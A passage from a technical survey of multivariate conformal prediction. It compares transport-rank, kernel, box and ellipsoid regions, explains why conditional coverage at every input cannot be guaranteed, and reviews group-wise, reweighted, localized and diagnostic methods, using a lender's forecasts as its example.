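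This is partly because latent regions are connected. In a simulation with two separate clusters of outcomes, they extended across the gap between the clusters, as transport regions do. Fang and colleagues reported better results for taxi trips. For one pickup point, their latent region was about as large as a union of balls, while boxes and ellipses were much larger. However, they used a different type of flow and showed only one input, whereas the median in the table summarizes many.

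Sampling accounts for most of the differences in computing time. Methods that simulate outcomes for each case, including both ball methods and the adaptive density method, typically took 100 to 200 times as long as those that don't. On a small simulated problem, the adaptive density method took 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for latent balls or a single density threshold. Boxes were the fastest, although their timing excludes simulating the outcomes used to compute their quantiles. These differences matter for a system that must respond in milliseconds, but not for a lender that scores customers overnight.

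### Transport ranks against boxes and ellipsoids

Klein and colleagues used the same experimental setup to test the transport rank of forecast errors on 24 datasets. They compared it with boxes that adapt to the input, Euclidean balls around the forecast, and Mahalanobis ellipsoids. With up to six outputs, transport usually gave the smallest mean region at similar coverage. It did so on 13 of 17 datasets according to a figure caption, but on 15 of 18 according to the main text. The appendix lists 17 datasets of this size, which supports the caption. Transport lost this advantage on datasets with 14 to 16 outputs.

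These results depend on the entropic map's regularization strength ε and on the number m of reference points in the ball. The next table shows mean region sizes with m = 32,768.

| Dataset (outputs) | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCOFI (2) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Taxi (2) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| atp7d (6) | 510 | 280 | 16 | 73 |
| scm1d (16) | 970,000 | 16 million | 110 | 100 |
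| oes10 (16) | 550 million | 6.5 billion | 7,600 | 190 |

With two outputs the choice of ε hardly matters, but with six or more a small ε is disastrous. The map then nearly reproduces the exact matching, which follows the accidents of the sample and has cells that extend to infinity. At the other extreme, a large ε makes the weights of the reference points almost equal. To first order, the map becomes

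$$T_\varepsilon(s) \approx c\,(s-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average error vector and c is a small constant. Calibration cancels the constant, so the region becomes a Euclidean ball around the average error. Raising ε therefore trades a flexible, noisy shape for a rigid, stable one, and with many outputs the data favor the rigid end.

A finer grid of reference points also helps mainly in higher dimensions. Increasing the grid from 4,096 to 32,768 points at ε = 0.1 left the ocean regions unchanged, halved those for atp7d, and shrank those for scm1d from 1,500 to 110. Klein and colleagues conclude that both m and ε should grow with the number of outputs. But their main comparison fixes ε at 0.1, so it may understate how well a tuned transport map performs with 16 outputs.

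### Exact assignment or an entropic map

Exact matching of n error vectors takes on the order of n³ operations, and an entropic map takes on the order of nm per pass of the Sinkhorn algorithm.

Whether exact matching or an entropic map takes less computation depends partly on the number of error vectors. For 1,000 vectors, exact matching takes about a billion operations, while an entropic map with 32,768 reference points takes 33 million per Sinkhorn pass, or 3.3 billion over 100 passes. For 10,000 vectors, exact matching takes a trillion operations and the entropic map takes 33 billion. The crossover point also depends on constants and hardware, and the Sinkhorn passes are easy to run in parallel.

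Checking whether a candidate outcome belongs to the region also takes computation. An exact map compares the candidate with its n reference points, and an entropic map compares it with all m. An ellipsoid requires only about d² multiplications per candidate, or about nine with three outputs, whereas the grid above requires 32,768 distance calculations.

### Two newer scores

Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, propose a compromise between the ellipsoid and the density level set. The score starts from a kernel, here $k(e,e')=\exp(-\|e-e'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, which measures the similarity of two error vectors. After centering the kernel values on the fitting sample, which the tildes indicate, the score of an error vector e is

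$$s(e) = \tilde k(e,e) - \tilde{\mathbf k}(e)^\top(\tilde K+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\tilde{\mathbf k}(e).$$

The vector $\tilde{\mathbf k}(e)$ contains the similarities of e to the fitting errors, and the matrix $\tilde K$ contains the similarities of the fitting errors to each other. The term $\tilde k(e,e)$ is low where many errors lie nearby, so it alone would give a density level set. The subtracted term further lowers the score along directions in which errors vary widely. A very large γ removes this correction, and replacing the kernel with an ordinary inner product gives the Mahalanobis ellipsoid. Fitting takes on the order of n³ operations, as exact matching does, and each later evaluation takes on the order of n².

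On three real datasets with 2 to 10 outputs, the kernel regions had 9% to 93% less volume than ellipsoids when the forecasts came from a linear model. Meyer and Xu obtained these outputs by adding variables to problems that originally had a single one, so the dependence between them may not be typical of other applications. Their simulation with two outputs also includes transport ranks, with the entropic score of Klein and colleagues:

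| Region | Linear model, 90% | Linear model, 99% | Neural network, 90% | Neural network, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box | 4.09 | 6.72 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Ellipsoid | 2.83 | 6.30 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| Density only | 3.15 | 5.30 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Transport rank | 2.95 | 5.05 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Kernel score | 2.50 | 4.42 | 0.48 | 1.04 |

At 99%, the ellipsoid has to grow in every direction to reach the most extreme errors, while transport and kernel regions grow mostly where the errors are. At 90%, the ellipsoid is slightly smaller than the transport region under the linear model. The choice of forecasting model matters more than the choice of region. Replacing the linear model with a neural network cut every 90% region to a fifth of its area or less, whereas the best score was better than the worst by a factor of 1.6.

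Rousseau and Messoudi also use boxes but try to improve their proportions. Their score is the smallest scaling factor at which a base box contains the error vector. If the base half-widths are 400 dollars for spending and 8 points for utilization, errors of 300 dollars and 10 points give ratios of 0.75 and 1.25, and the score is the larger ratio, 1.25. The base half-widths are quantiles of each output's errors, computed with the future case included, so the method needs no second calibration split.

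Including the future case can move each half-width between two neighboring calibration errors. The method handles this with a single outer box or with a tighter "staircase", a union of up to $2^d$ boxes. In large samples the neighboring errors nearly coincide, so the staircase differs little from a box. The staircase had the best average rank by volume, 2.03 among seven methods, and came first on 12 of 29 datasets. All seven were box-type methods, four of them variants of the scaling score, so the study doesn't show how the staircase compares with ellipsoids or transport ranks.

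One variant, which set the base width at the 80% quantile, also reached only 79% coverage on one dataset, against a target of 90%. The model predicted one output perfectly for more than 80% of cases in that dataset, so the base width for that output was zero. The default avoided this by using the target coverage as the quantile level.

### Why many outputs are hard

The data needed to estimate a transport map grow exponentially with the number of outputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. At the worst-case rate for a single distribution, halving the map's typical error with 16 outputs takes about 65,000 times as much data. Calibration keeps coverage at its target, so the error affects only the region's shape and size.

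The other flexible scores have related problems as the number of outputs grows. For a standard normal distribution with two outputs, two random draws are typically about 2 units apart, and a disc of radius 2.1 holds 90% of the probability. With 16 outputs, the typical distance is 5.7 and the 90% radius is 4.9. Simulated outcomes are then seldom close to the true one, so unions of balls need a large radius. Density estimates also get worse. In Meyer and Xu's tests, the density-only score did better than the ellipsoid in almost every configuration with up to four outputs, but worse in most configurations with six or more.

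A region's volume becomes harder to estimate as the number of outputs grows. The simplest method is to scatter random points in an enclosing box and count how many fall inside the region. A round region fills 79% of its box with two outputs, but only 0.25% with ten and 0.0004% with sixteen, so few points land inside it. Meyer and Xu stopped at ten outputs for this reason.

Dheur and colleagues instead draw K outcomes from the predictive model and weight each by its inverse density:

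$$\hat V(x) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{\mathbf 1\{\hat Y_k\in \hat C(x)\}}{\hat p(\hat Y_k\mid x)} .$$

Estimating a region's size from weighted model draws works well if the model is right. For a standard normal and a ball containing 80% of the probability, 100 draws give a standard error of 7% with two outputs and 18% with sixteen. But if the region extends to places where the model has almost no density, a rare draw there receives an enormous weight. For two datasets with eight outputs, Klein and colleagues report a mean size of 2 × 10¹³ over ten repetitions, with a standard error as large as the mean. This would result if one repetition supplied almost the entire total.

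As outputs are added, mean volume also increasingly favors fixed-size regions over adaptive ones, even when the fixed regions have uneven coverage. Suppose that half of the inputs have round normal errors and the other half have errors three times as large. A ball of fixed size with 90% marginal coverage contains nearly all outcomes in the easy half and 80% in the difficult half. Its area is 26% larger than the average area of balls that adapt to the input when there are two outputs, but its volume is 35% smaller than their average when there are 16, although its coverage is just as uneven. This may partly explain the huge means for adaptive methods on scm1d, and it makes it hard to trust comparisons of fixed and adaptive regions by mean size.

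Even an exact volume is hard to interpret, because widening every side of a box by 10% multiplies its volume by 1.2 with two outputs and by 4.6 with sixteen. Taking the d-th root of a volume ratio, where d is the number of outputs, converts it to an average change in width. On Meyer and Xu's housing data at 90% coverage, the kernel regions have 13% less volume than ellipsoids with two outputs, 78% less with six and 79% less with ten. These are width reductions of 7%, 22% and 14%, so the benefit per output peaks well before ten outputs. For oes10, the fortyfold difference in volume between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 is a difference of about 26% in width.

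### When a box or an ellipsoid is enough

An ellipsoid is the natural choice when forecast errors have a roughly elliptical distribution. If the errors are normal with the same covariance at every input, an ellipsoid is the smallest region that contains a given probability, and a more flexible score can only add estimation error. An ellipsoid also needs little data, because a covariance matrix has 6 distinct entries with three outputs and 136 with sixteen. With a few hundred calibration cases and many outputs, a transport map is unlikely to improve the region's shape enough to justify splitting the calibration cases to fit it.

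A box is better when people will use the outputs separately. Suppose the lender's three errors are independent and standard normal. The 90% ball has 13% less volume than the 90% cube, but a loan officer who reads off one range per output gets ±2.50 from the ball and ±2.11 from the cube. With 16 outputs, the cube has 26 times the volume of the ball, but its ranges are ±2.72, compared with ±4.85 for the ball. The ball is smaller because it excludes combinations of large errors, which helps a program that checks whole vectors but not someone who reads each range separately.

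Transport ranks and kernel scores are most worthwhile when there are two to about six outputs, the errors are visibly curved or skewed, and thousands of calibration cases are available. If the outcomes form separate clusters, a density level set is the better choice. Plotting the forecast errors two outputs at a time takes almost no computation and shows many of these features before a transport map is fitted.

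## Why coverage at every input cannot be guaranteed

A well-chosen score makes coverage more even across inputs. But no procedure using finite data can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every distribution unless its regions are uselessly large. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove this for a single output. Their argument also applies to output vectors, with volume in place of length.

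### What a finite sample cannot reveal

Suppose a procedure computes $\hat C$ from n independent observations and has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution. If no single input value has positive probability, then the region $\hat C(x)$ has infinite expected volume at almost every input x.

The proof changes the true distribution P on a set E of inputs around x that is so small that the sample will probably miss it. Let y be any output vector, even an absurd one, such as one with monthly spending of ten million dollars. Let Q be a distribution that agrees with P outside E but gives every customer in E the outcome y.

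The procedure must also have conditional coverage under Q, so with data from Q, its region at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α. Samples from P and Q can differ only if one of the n inputs falls in E, which has probability at most $n\,P_X(E)$. Hence, with data from P,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(y \in \hat C(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha - n\,P_X(E).$$

Without point masses, E can have arbitrarily small probability, so the last term disappears. Every output vector then belongs to the region with probability at least 1 − α, and

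$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{vol}\,\hat C(x)\big] = \int \mathbb{P}\big(y\in\hat C(x)\big)\,dy \;\ge\; \int (1-\alpha)\,dy = \infty .$$

If a set E has probability one in a million, a sample of 1,000 observations will contain no points from E 99.9% of the time, so the lender cannot use its data to rule out a tiny group of customers who behave differently from everyone else.

Vovk's proof spreads Y over a very wide interval instead of placing it at one point. This gives a stronger conclusion, that the region is infinite with probability at least 1 − α. That probability cannot be raised, because the uninformative procedure described earlier, which returns the whole output space with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, has conditional coverage. (Lei and Wasserman's preprint puts the probability of unbounded regions at 1, which is too high even without outside randomness, since the data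 can supply the random draw.)

The problem remains when outputs are bounded, even though the region's volume is then finite. Every possible output vector still belongs to the region with probability at least 1 − α, so at a 90% target the region fills at least 90% of the possible range on average.

Rounding the inputs doesn't help much either. It creates point masses, but the argument still applies to any value rare enough that the sample may miss it. With 1,000 observations and a 90% target, the region's expected volume is infinite at every input value whose probability is below about 0.23%. A lender that records age, income and length of credit history has many combinations this rare. Vovk points out that if a value recurs often, one can calibrate on the cases with exactly that value.

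### Coverage on every group above a certain size

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker requirement. It ignores very small groups and asks for

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in\hat C(X)\,\big|\,X\in G\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{whenever } \mathbb{P}(X\in G)\ge\delta,$$

for every distribution and every set G of inputs. With α = δ = 0.1, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the customers must have 90% coverage.

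Marginal coverage at level 1 − αδ, here 99%, is enough to guarantee 90% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. If the regions miss 1% of all customers and every miss falls in the same tenth, the miss rate in that tenth is 10%. However, the higher level requires larger regions. For two independent standard normal errors, the 99% disc has exactly twice the area of the 90% disc.

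Barber and colleagues show that hardly anything better is possible. Write $L_P(1-\beta)$ for the smallest expected volume of any region with marginal coverage 1 − β when P is known. If the inputs have no point masses, every method that meets the requirement satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{vol}\,\hat C(X)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{0\le c\le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1-c\,\alpha\delta).$$

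The original result is for intervals, but the same proof works for volumes. Setting c = 1 gives the 99% region. Smaller values of c correspond to choosing at random between an even larger region and the empty set. If the two normal errors don't depend on the input, the infimum is at c = 1, so no method can have a smaller expected area than the 99% disc.

The reason is that G can be any set. In a large but finite population where no two customers have identical inputs, each input identifies one customer, so some set of inputs corresponds to exactly the customers with the most extreme tenth of outcomes. The region must include 90% of those outcomes, which leaves at most 1% of all outcomes outside it. Nobody could describe this group before seeing the outcomes, and a lender has no reason to care about it.

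Reversing the same counting argument shows that marginal coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) proves that a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. At a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least half of the customers have coverage of 80% or more, and at least 80% have coverage of 50% or more. For a 90% share, the guaranteed coverage is zero. The bound also doesn't identify which customers are poorly covered.

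Colombo's second bound uses the variance V of conditional coverage over inputs:

$$\mathbb{P}_X\Big(\text{coverage at } X \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sqrt{V(1-\delta)/\delta}\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

If coverage has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, at least 90% of the inputs have coverage of 75% or more. But the variance of coverage, V, is unknown, and Colombo estimates it by averaging hits and misses over about log n neighboring cases. For a crime dataset of about 2,000 cases, that means five neighbors. With five neighbors, chance alone would produce an estimate of about 0.0095 even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere. The reported estimates were between 0.007 and 0.010, so they can't be used to distinguish even coverage from uneven coverage.

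### Groups named in advance

If the user divides the inputs into groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$ before calibration, the impossibility disappears. One calibrates each group separately, using only its own cases, and the usual rank argument gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in\hat C(X)\,\big|\,X\in G_k\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K,$$

for exchangeable data of any distribution and sample size. Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails with a permitted error rate of 5%, using 999 of them for calibration. The groups were legitimate email and spam, so they depended on the output, which the same proof allows. Over eight runs, ordinary calibration had an average error rate of 3.6% on legitimate email and 9.1% on spam. Separate calibration brought the rates to 5.1% and 5.2%.

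Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases for each threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases in 20 equal groups, each threshold rests on 50 cases, and a group's coverage varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases. Coverage is still an average within each group, so it can meet the target for self-employed customers overall but be poor for those in one trade.

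Groups may overlap, as when one customer is both self-employed and under 30. Barber and colleagues then compute a threshold for every listed group with enough calibration data, and give each customer the largest threshold among their groups. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every listed group of probability at least δ. But because each customer gets the threshold of their most difficult group, the other groups are likely to have more coverage than required. If the list is long or infinite, finding the largest threshold may also be infeasible.

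How long the list can be depends on its richness, which Barber and colleagues measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the listed groups can pick out every subset. The list of all balls in a space of m inputs, which represent groups of similar customers, has dimension m + 1. If the listed groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, the lower bound from the previous section applies again, at least for methods whose guarantee extends to all exchangeable data. If the dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, the thresholds are close to those computed from the true distribution. With 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 12, and an unspecified constant in the theorem could reduce it further.

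### Coverage under a class of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, replace the list of groups with a class of functions. Conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every input is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in\hat C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0 \quad\text{for every bounded function } f .$$

Since the full condition cannot be achieved, the user picks a smaller class of functions $\mathcal F$. If it contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains the indicator functions of groups, the condition is coverage within each group, and the groups may overlap. Any other nonnegative $f$ reweights the population. If $f$ is proportional to age, for example, a 60-year-old customer counts twice as much as a 30-year-old.

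The method gives each input its own threshold by regressing the calibration scores on D chosen features, using the check loss at level 1 − α. The regression also includes the new case, with a trial score. When the loss is minimized, scores above and below the fitted threshold balance under every weighting f in the class $\mathcal F$, apart from scores exactly on the threshold. Because the new case is exchangeable with the others, this balance applies to it on average. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in the population reweighted by any nonnegative f in $\mathcal F$, for any distribution and sample size.

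Coverage can be too high, however. With continuous scores, up to D of them lie exactly on the threshold, so coverage in a group G whose indicator belongs to the class can be as high as

$$1-\alpha+\frac{D}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)} .$$

For 20 features and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the excess is at most 2 percentage points with 10,000 calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, the limit is above 100%, so it is uninformative. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists further drawbacks: the user must know in advance which class matters, each new case needs its own threshold, and the regions tend to be larger. An infinite-dimensional class needs regularization, which relaxes the exact guarantee.

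With several outputs, a threshold that varies with the input has another limitation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, note that it can enlarge or shrink a region but cannot tilt it. If errors in spending and utilization move together for one group and in opposite directions for another, a fixed ellipse suits at most one of them. Bao and colleagues therefore choose the region's shape during calibration as well, by solving

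$$\min_{C}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(Z)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\notin C(X)\}-\alpha\big)-f(Z)^2\big].$$

Here Z is the variable on which coverage should not depend. It can be an attribute such as sex, which the lender may have in its calibration data but not be allowed to use in a decision. For a given region, the best f(z) is half the gap between the miss rate at z and α. If the class contains that function, the inner maximum equals a quarter of the mean squared gap. The accompanying theory bounds this mean, which is a weaker guarantee than coverage of at least 1 − α under every reweighting.

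### Calibrating near the input

Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs resemble the new one. Its simplest version takes a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, with kernel weights centered on the new input x. This version can lose even marginal coverage, because the weights depend on the new input differently than on the calibration inputs.

*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) describes two repairs. Guan's version converts each score into its estimated rank among the scores of similar cases, then calibrates these ranks in the ordinary way. Hore and Barber's version draws a random point near x and centers the weights there. Given the random point, the new case and the weighted calibration cases all behave like draws from the population weighted toward that point. Coverage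 is therefore at least 1 − α both marginally and on average over customers near the random point.

Both versions have exact marginal coverage, but at a fixed input they only approach the target. Up to logarithmic factors, the conditional error is of order

$$(n h^m)^{-1/2} + h ,$$

where h is the bandwidth and m the number of inputs. The first term comes from having few cases in the window, and the second from using cases that are not quite alike. The best compromise, $h=n^{-1/(m+2)}$, gives an error of the same order as h. Halving it takes 32 times as much data with three inputs and 4,096 times as much with ten. The randomized version has the additional drawback that two identical customers can receive different regions.

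### Smoothness and the sources of conditional error

These convergence rates require the distribution of Y to change only gradually with the input, so that neighboring cases are informative about the outcomes at x. The impossibility proof violates this assumption because its outcomes change abruptly at the edge of E.

Under such conditions Lei and Wasserman obtained a limit theorem for a single output. They divide the input space into cells that shrink as n grows, and calibrate within each cell. Coverage within every cell is exact in finite samples, and conditional coverage approaches the target at all inputs simultaneously. The part by which their region differs from the smallest region with the right conditional coverage shrinks at the rate

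$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/(m+2+1/\beta)},$$

where β measures the smoothness of the density of Y. No method has a better worst-case rate over the same class of distributions. With three inputs and β = 1, halving the difference takes roughly 64 times as much data. And the user has to take the smoothness on trust, because a sample that cannot reveal E cannot rule it out either.

Researchers had mostly analyzed such methods one at a time. The unified theory of Min and colleagues bounds the gap between conditional coverage and its target for many of them at once:

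$$\big|\mathbb{P}(Y\in\hat C(x)\mid X=x)-(1-\alpha)\big| \;\le\; C_x\,\big(\text{score error}+\text{calibration error}+\text{mismatch}\big).$$

Score error is the distance between the fitted score and the one unlimited data would give. Calibration error comes from estimating a threshold from n cases. Mismatch is the gap between the threshold needed at input x and the one the method would use with unlimited data. For example, the lender's common threshold of 385 for absolute spending errors is too high for salaried customers and too low for the self-employed, however much data the lender collects.

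| Method | Score error | Calibration error | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, one threshold | none | $n^{-1/2}$ | does not shrink |
| Score from fitted conditional quantiles | training error | $n^{-1/2}$ | none |
| Localized, ranks among similar cases | $(nh^m)^{-1/2}+h$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | none |
| Localized, random center | none | $(nh^m)^{-1/2}$ | $h$ |
| Reweighting class with D features | $(D/n)^{1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $\Delta^{1/2}$ |

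In the last row, Δ is the check loss of the best threshold function in the class minus that of the true conditional quantile. The rates in that row apply to the average error over inputs. All rates omit logarithmic factors.

The decomposition shows which remedy a method needs. A larger calibration set does little if the score relies on a poorly trained quantile model. Methods that apply the same threshold to absolute errors at every input don't benefit from better training. Min and colleagues also use estimated mismatch to choose between candidate scores. But the theory assumes independent data and a well-behaved score distribution, and the constant $C_x$ depends on the unknown distribution, so the lender cannot use it to determine whether 2,000 cases are enough for 85% coverage at a particular input.

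### How center-outward regions can have exact content at every input

The impossibility theorem rules out a single rule that turns n observations into informative regions with conditional coverage under every distribution P. Del Barrio and colleagues' population regions have exact probability content without contradicting the theorem, because they depend on P itself, which is unknown.

The distributions P and Q from the proof illustrate the difference. Let Q spread the outcomes in E over a small ball around y, so that they have a density. The population regions in E then differ between P and Q, but a sample with no points in E is the same under both, so the estimated regions are the same too. Under Q, these estimated regions may cover outcomes in E with probability zero.

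Without assumptions, one cannot even put useful error bars on the population region. For one output, the region's endpoints are conditional quantiles, and *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that conditional quantiles have no non-trivial distribution-free confidence interval when the distribution has no point masses. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that locating the conditional median is as hard as predicting a new outcome. These results are compatible with the consistency of the center-outward estimator, because consistency concerns a growing sample from one fixed distribution, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on that distribution.

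The population regions have exact content because the true center-outward rank is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input. Its 1 − α quantile is 1 − α everywhere, so the mismatch is zero. Dheur and colleagues use the same property when they replace a score with its conditional distribution function. Calibrating estimated conditional ranks therefore guarantees marginal coverage and leaves only score error and calibration error at each input.

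Min and colleagues treat a single output, but their bound uses the score, which is one number even when the output is a vector. Applying the bound to center-outward ranks would require the probability that the estimated rank is off by more than a given amount to fall faster than 1/n. The consistency theorem of del Barrio and colleagues is not enough, because it gives no rate.

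## Adapting regions when the error varies with the input

Suppose the lender forecasts two outputs, in standardized units. The two errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation 1 for 90% of customers and 3 for the other 10%. A disc of radius r around the forecast misses a share $e^{-r^2/2}$ of the outcomes in the easy group and $e^{-r^2/18}$ in the hard group. Marginal coverage of 90% therefore requires

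$$0.9\,e^{-r^2/2} + 0.1\,e^{-r^2/18} = 0.1,$$

which gives a radius of about 2.59. This disc covers 96.5% of the easy cases but only 31% of the hard ones. Discs with a radius of 2.15 times the local standard deviation cover 90% of each group.

| Regions with 90% marginal coverage | Easy cases covered | Hard cases covered | Mean area | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disc for everyone | 96.5% | 31% | 21.1 | 21.1 |
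| Smallest possible mean area | 94.4% | 50% | 20.3 | 18.2 |
| Radius 2.15 × local standard deviation | 90% | 90% | 26.0 | 14.5 |

The adaptive discs have the largest mean area because each hard disc is nine times the size of an easy one. Ranking by mean area would therefore place the single disc above them. The second row shows the smallest mean area that any method can achieve, but its regions miss half of the hard outcomes. A single density threshold gives exactly these regions when the model is perfect, so a better model would not help.

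Ranking by median area puts the adaptive discs first instead of last, but it can also mislead. A method could return the whole plane for every hard case and shrink the easy discs to an area of 13.8 without losing marginal coverage. Comparing sizes is fair only between methods with similar coverage at each input.

### Searching for poorly covered inputs

A tester who knows the two groups can count the misses in each. Real data come without such labels, so the tester has to search for inputs with poor coverage. *Knowing what you know* (2020) introduced *worst-slab coverage* for this purpose. For a direction v, a slab is the slice of the input space where $v^\top x$ lies between two limits a and b. The tester draws 1,000 random directions and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the test cases.

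If the hard customers are the tenth with the lowest incomes, a slab along the income axis with δ = 0.1 can isolate them and show their 31% coverage. With δ = 0.2, the slab must contain at least as many easy customers as hard ones, and the lowest coverage is about 64%. Random directions also work less well with many inputs. If there are 50 inputs and only income matters, even the best of 1,000 random directions is usually more than 60° away from the income axis, so its slabs mix easy and hard customers.

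Other diagnostics cluster the inputs, for example with k-means, and report the lowest coverage in any cluster or the average gap between a cluster's coverage and the target.

All of these figures make coverage look worse than it is when there are few test cases. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% at every input, and a tester divides 200 test cases into ten slabs of 20. The lowest of the ten coverage rates averages 79% by chance alone. With 2,000 test cases, it averages 87%. A search over 1,000 directions examines far more slabs, so its bias is larger. Average gaps are biased too. In clusters of 20 cases, the average gap is about 5 percentage points even when true coverage is exactly 90%.

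*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) distinguishes this biased version of worst-slab coverage from one that finds the worst slab on one part of the test data and measures its coverage on the other. Splitting the data removes the selection bias, but with 20 held-out cases in the chosen slab, the standard error is still about 7 points, and the slab chosen on the first part may not be the worst one. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) notes that the selected slab also differs between algorithms, so two methods' worst-slab figures may describe different customers.

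Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, replace the search with a classification problem. Label each test case 1 if its region contains the outcome and 0 if not, then train a classifier to predict this label from the input. If conditional coverage is exactly 90%, no classifier can beat the constant prediction 0.9. With squared loss, the largest possible improvement over the constant equals

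$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(X)-(1-\alpha))^2\big],$$

where p(x) is the coverage at input x. For the single disc above, the constant prediction has a loss of 0.090 and a classifier that knows the groups has a loss of 0.052. The difference, 0.038, corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 20 percentage points.

The tester uses cross-validation, so each classifier is judged only on cases it was not trained on. A weak classifier then underestimates the gap on average, whereas a search over slabs exaggerates it. In one illustration by Braun and colleagues, a small neural network estimated an average absolute gap of 7.6 points for a method that does not adapt to the input. The drawback is that a result near zero can mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier failed to find the pattern.

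### A transport map for each neighborhood

Thurin and colleagues adapt their calibrated transport ranks to the input in a version called OT-CP+. It applies the nearest-neighbor estimator of del Barrio and colleagues to forecast errors:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases.
2. For each case in the second part, find the k cases in the first part with the closest inputs. Match their error vectors to k reference vectors in the unit ball, and use the resulting map to rank the case's own error.
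3. Let ρ be the $\lceil (n_2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these $n_2$ ranks.
4. For a new input x, compute the map from its own k neighbors in the first part, and return every outcome whose error has a rank of at most ρ.

Every input shares the same rank ρ, but the error length at that rank varies with the input. In the two-group example, rank 0.9 corresponds to an error of length 2.15 among the easy cases and 6.44 among the hard ones.

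The marginal guarantee is exact, for the same reason as in OT-CP. It holds for every distribution, sample size and k, even if the neighbors are poorly chosen.

Conditional coverage holds only in the limit and needs stronger assumptions. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. At almost every input, the errors must meet the regularity condition of del Barrio and colleagues (density bounds and convex support). Both parts of the data must grow without limit, with k → ∞ and $k/n_1 \to 0$. Thurin and colleagues prove that the coverage at a random input then converges to 1 − α in probability, but their theorem gives no rate. The local ranks become uniform at each input, so the calibrated radius ρ also tends to 1 − α.

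The two-group example shows what can go wrong before the limit. Suppose difficulty depends on a single, uniformly distributed input, with the hard cases in the top tenth of its range, and k is a tenth of the first part. A customer just inside the hard range then has equal numbers of easy and hard neighbors. The 90% disc for that mixture has radius 5.4 and covers 80% of the hard outcomes, still a great improvement on 31%. Customers just below the boundary get nearly the same disc and almost complete coverage.

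Thurin and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with one input between 0 and 2 and an error variance proportional to that input. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target within separate parts of the input range. This is a favorable case because close neighbors are plentiful with a single input, and their errors are similar when the variance changes gradually.

They then used six datasets from the Mulan collection, with 2 to 16 outputs, and took a tenth of the calibration data as neighbors. To check conditional coverage, they formed five groups around randomly chosen centers, each containing a tenth of the test data, and reported the lowest coverage among the five. For OT-CP+, this worst-set coverage stayed close to the target on all six datasets. For ellipsoids with a covariance matrix estimated from the neighbors, it fell below the target and varied more. But OT-CP+ produced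 larger regions on average and took longer to compute.

OT-CP+ tended to exceed its coverage target on the two smallest datasets, atp1d with 337 cases and jura with 359. Tied ranks probably explain much of this. For atp1d, a quarter of the cases gives 84 for calibration, and a tenth of those gives eight neighbors, so an error can receive at most eight different ranks. If the cases were spread evenly over these ranks, the lowest seven would hold 87.5%, so a 90% target would require all eight. A region that accepts all eight ranks is the whole output space, unless ties are broken at random.

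The test groups for atp1d are equally small, with about eight cases each. If true coverage were exactly 90% everywhere and the groups did not overlap, the lowest coverage among five groups would average about 77%. A worst-set figure near 90% therefore suggests overcoverage in a dataset of this size. The larger datasets provide better evidence. rf1 has 9,125 cases, so each group has about 228 test cases, and exactly 90% coverage would give a worst-set figure of about 88%.

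### Converting scores to conditional ranks

Close neighbors become scarce when there are many inputs. A model that predicts the whole distribution of Y can supply the local comparison instead. Dheur and colleagues take any score s and replace it with its conditional distribution function,

$$s_{\text{CDF}}(x,y) = \mathbb{P}\big(s(X,Y)\le s(x,y)\,\big|\,X=x\big).$$

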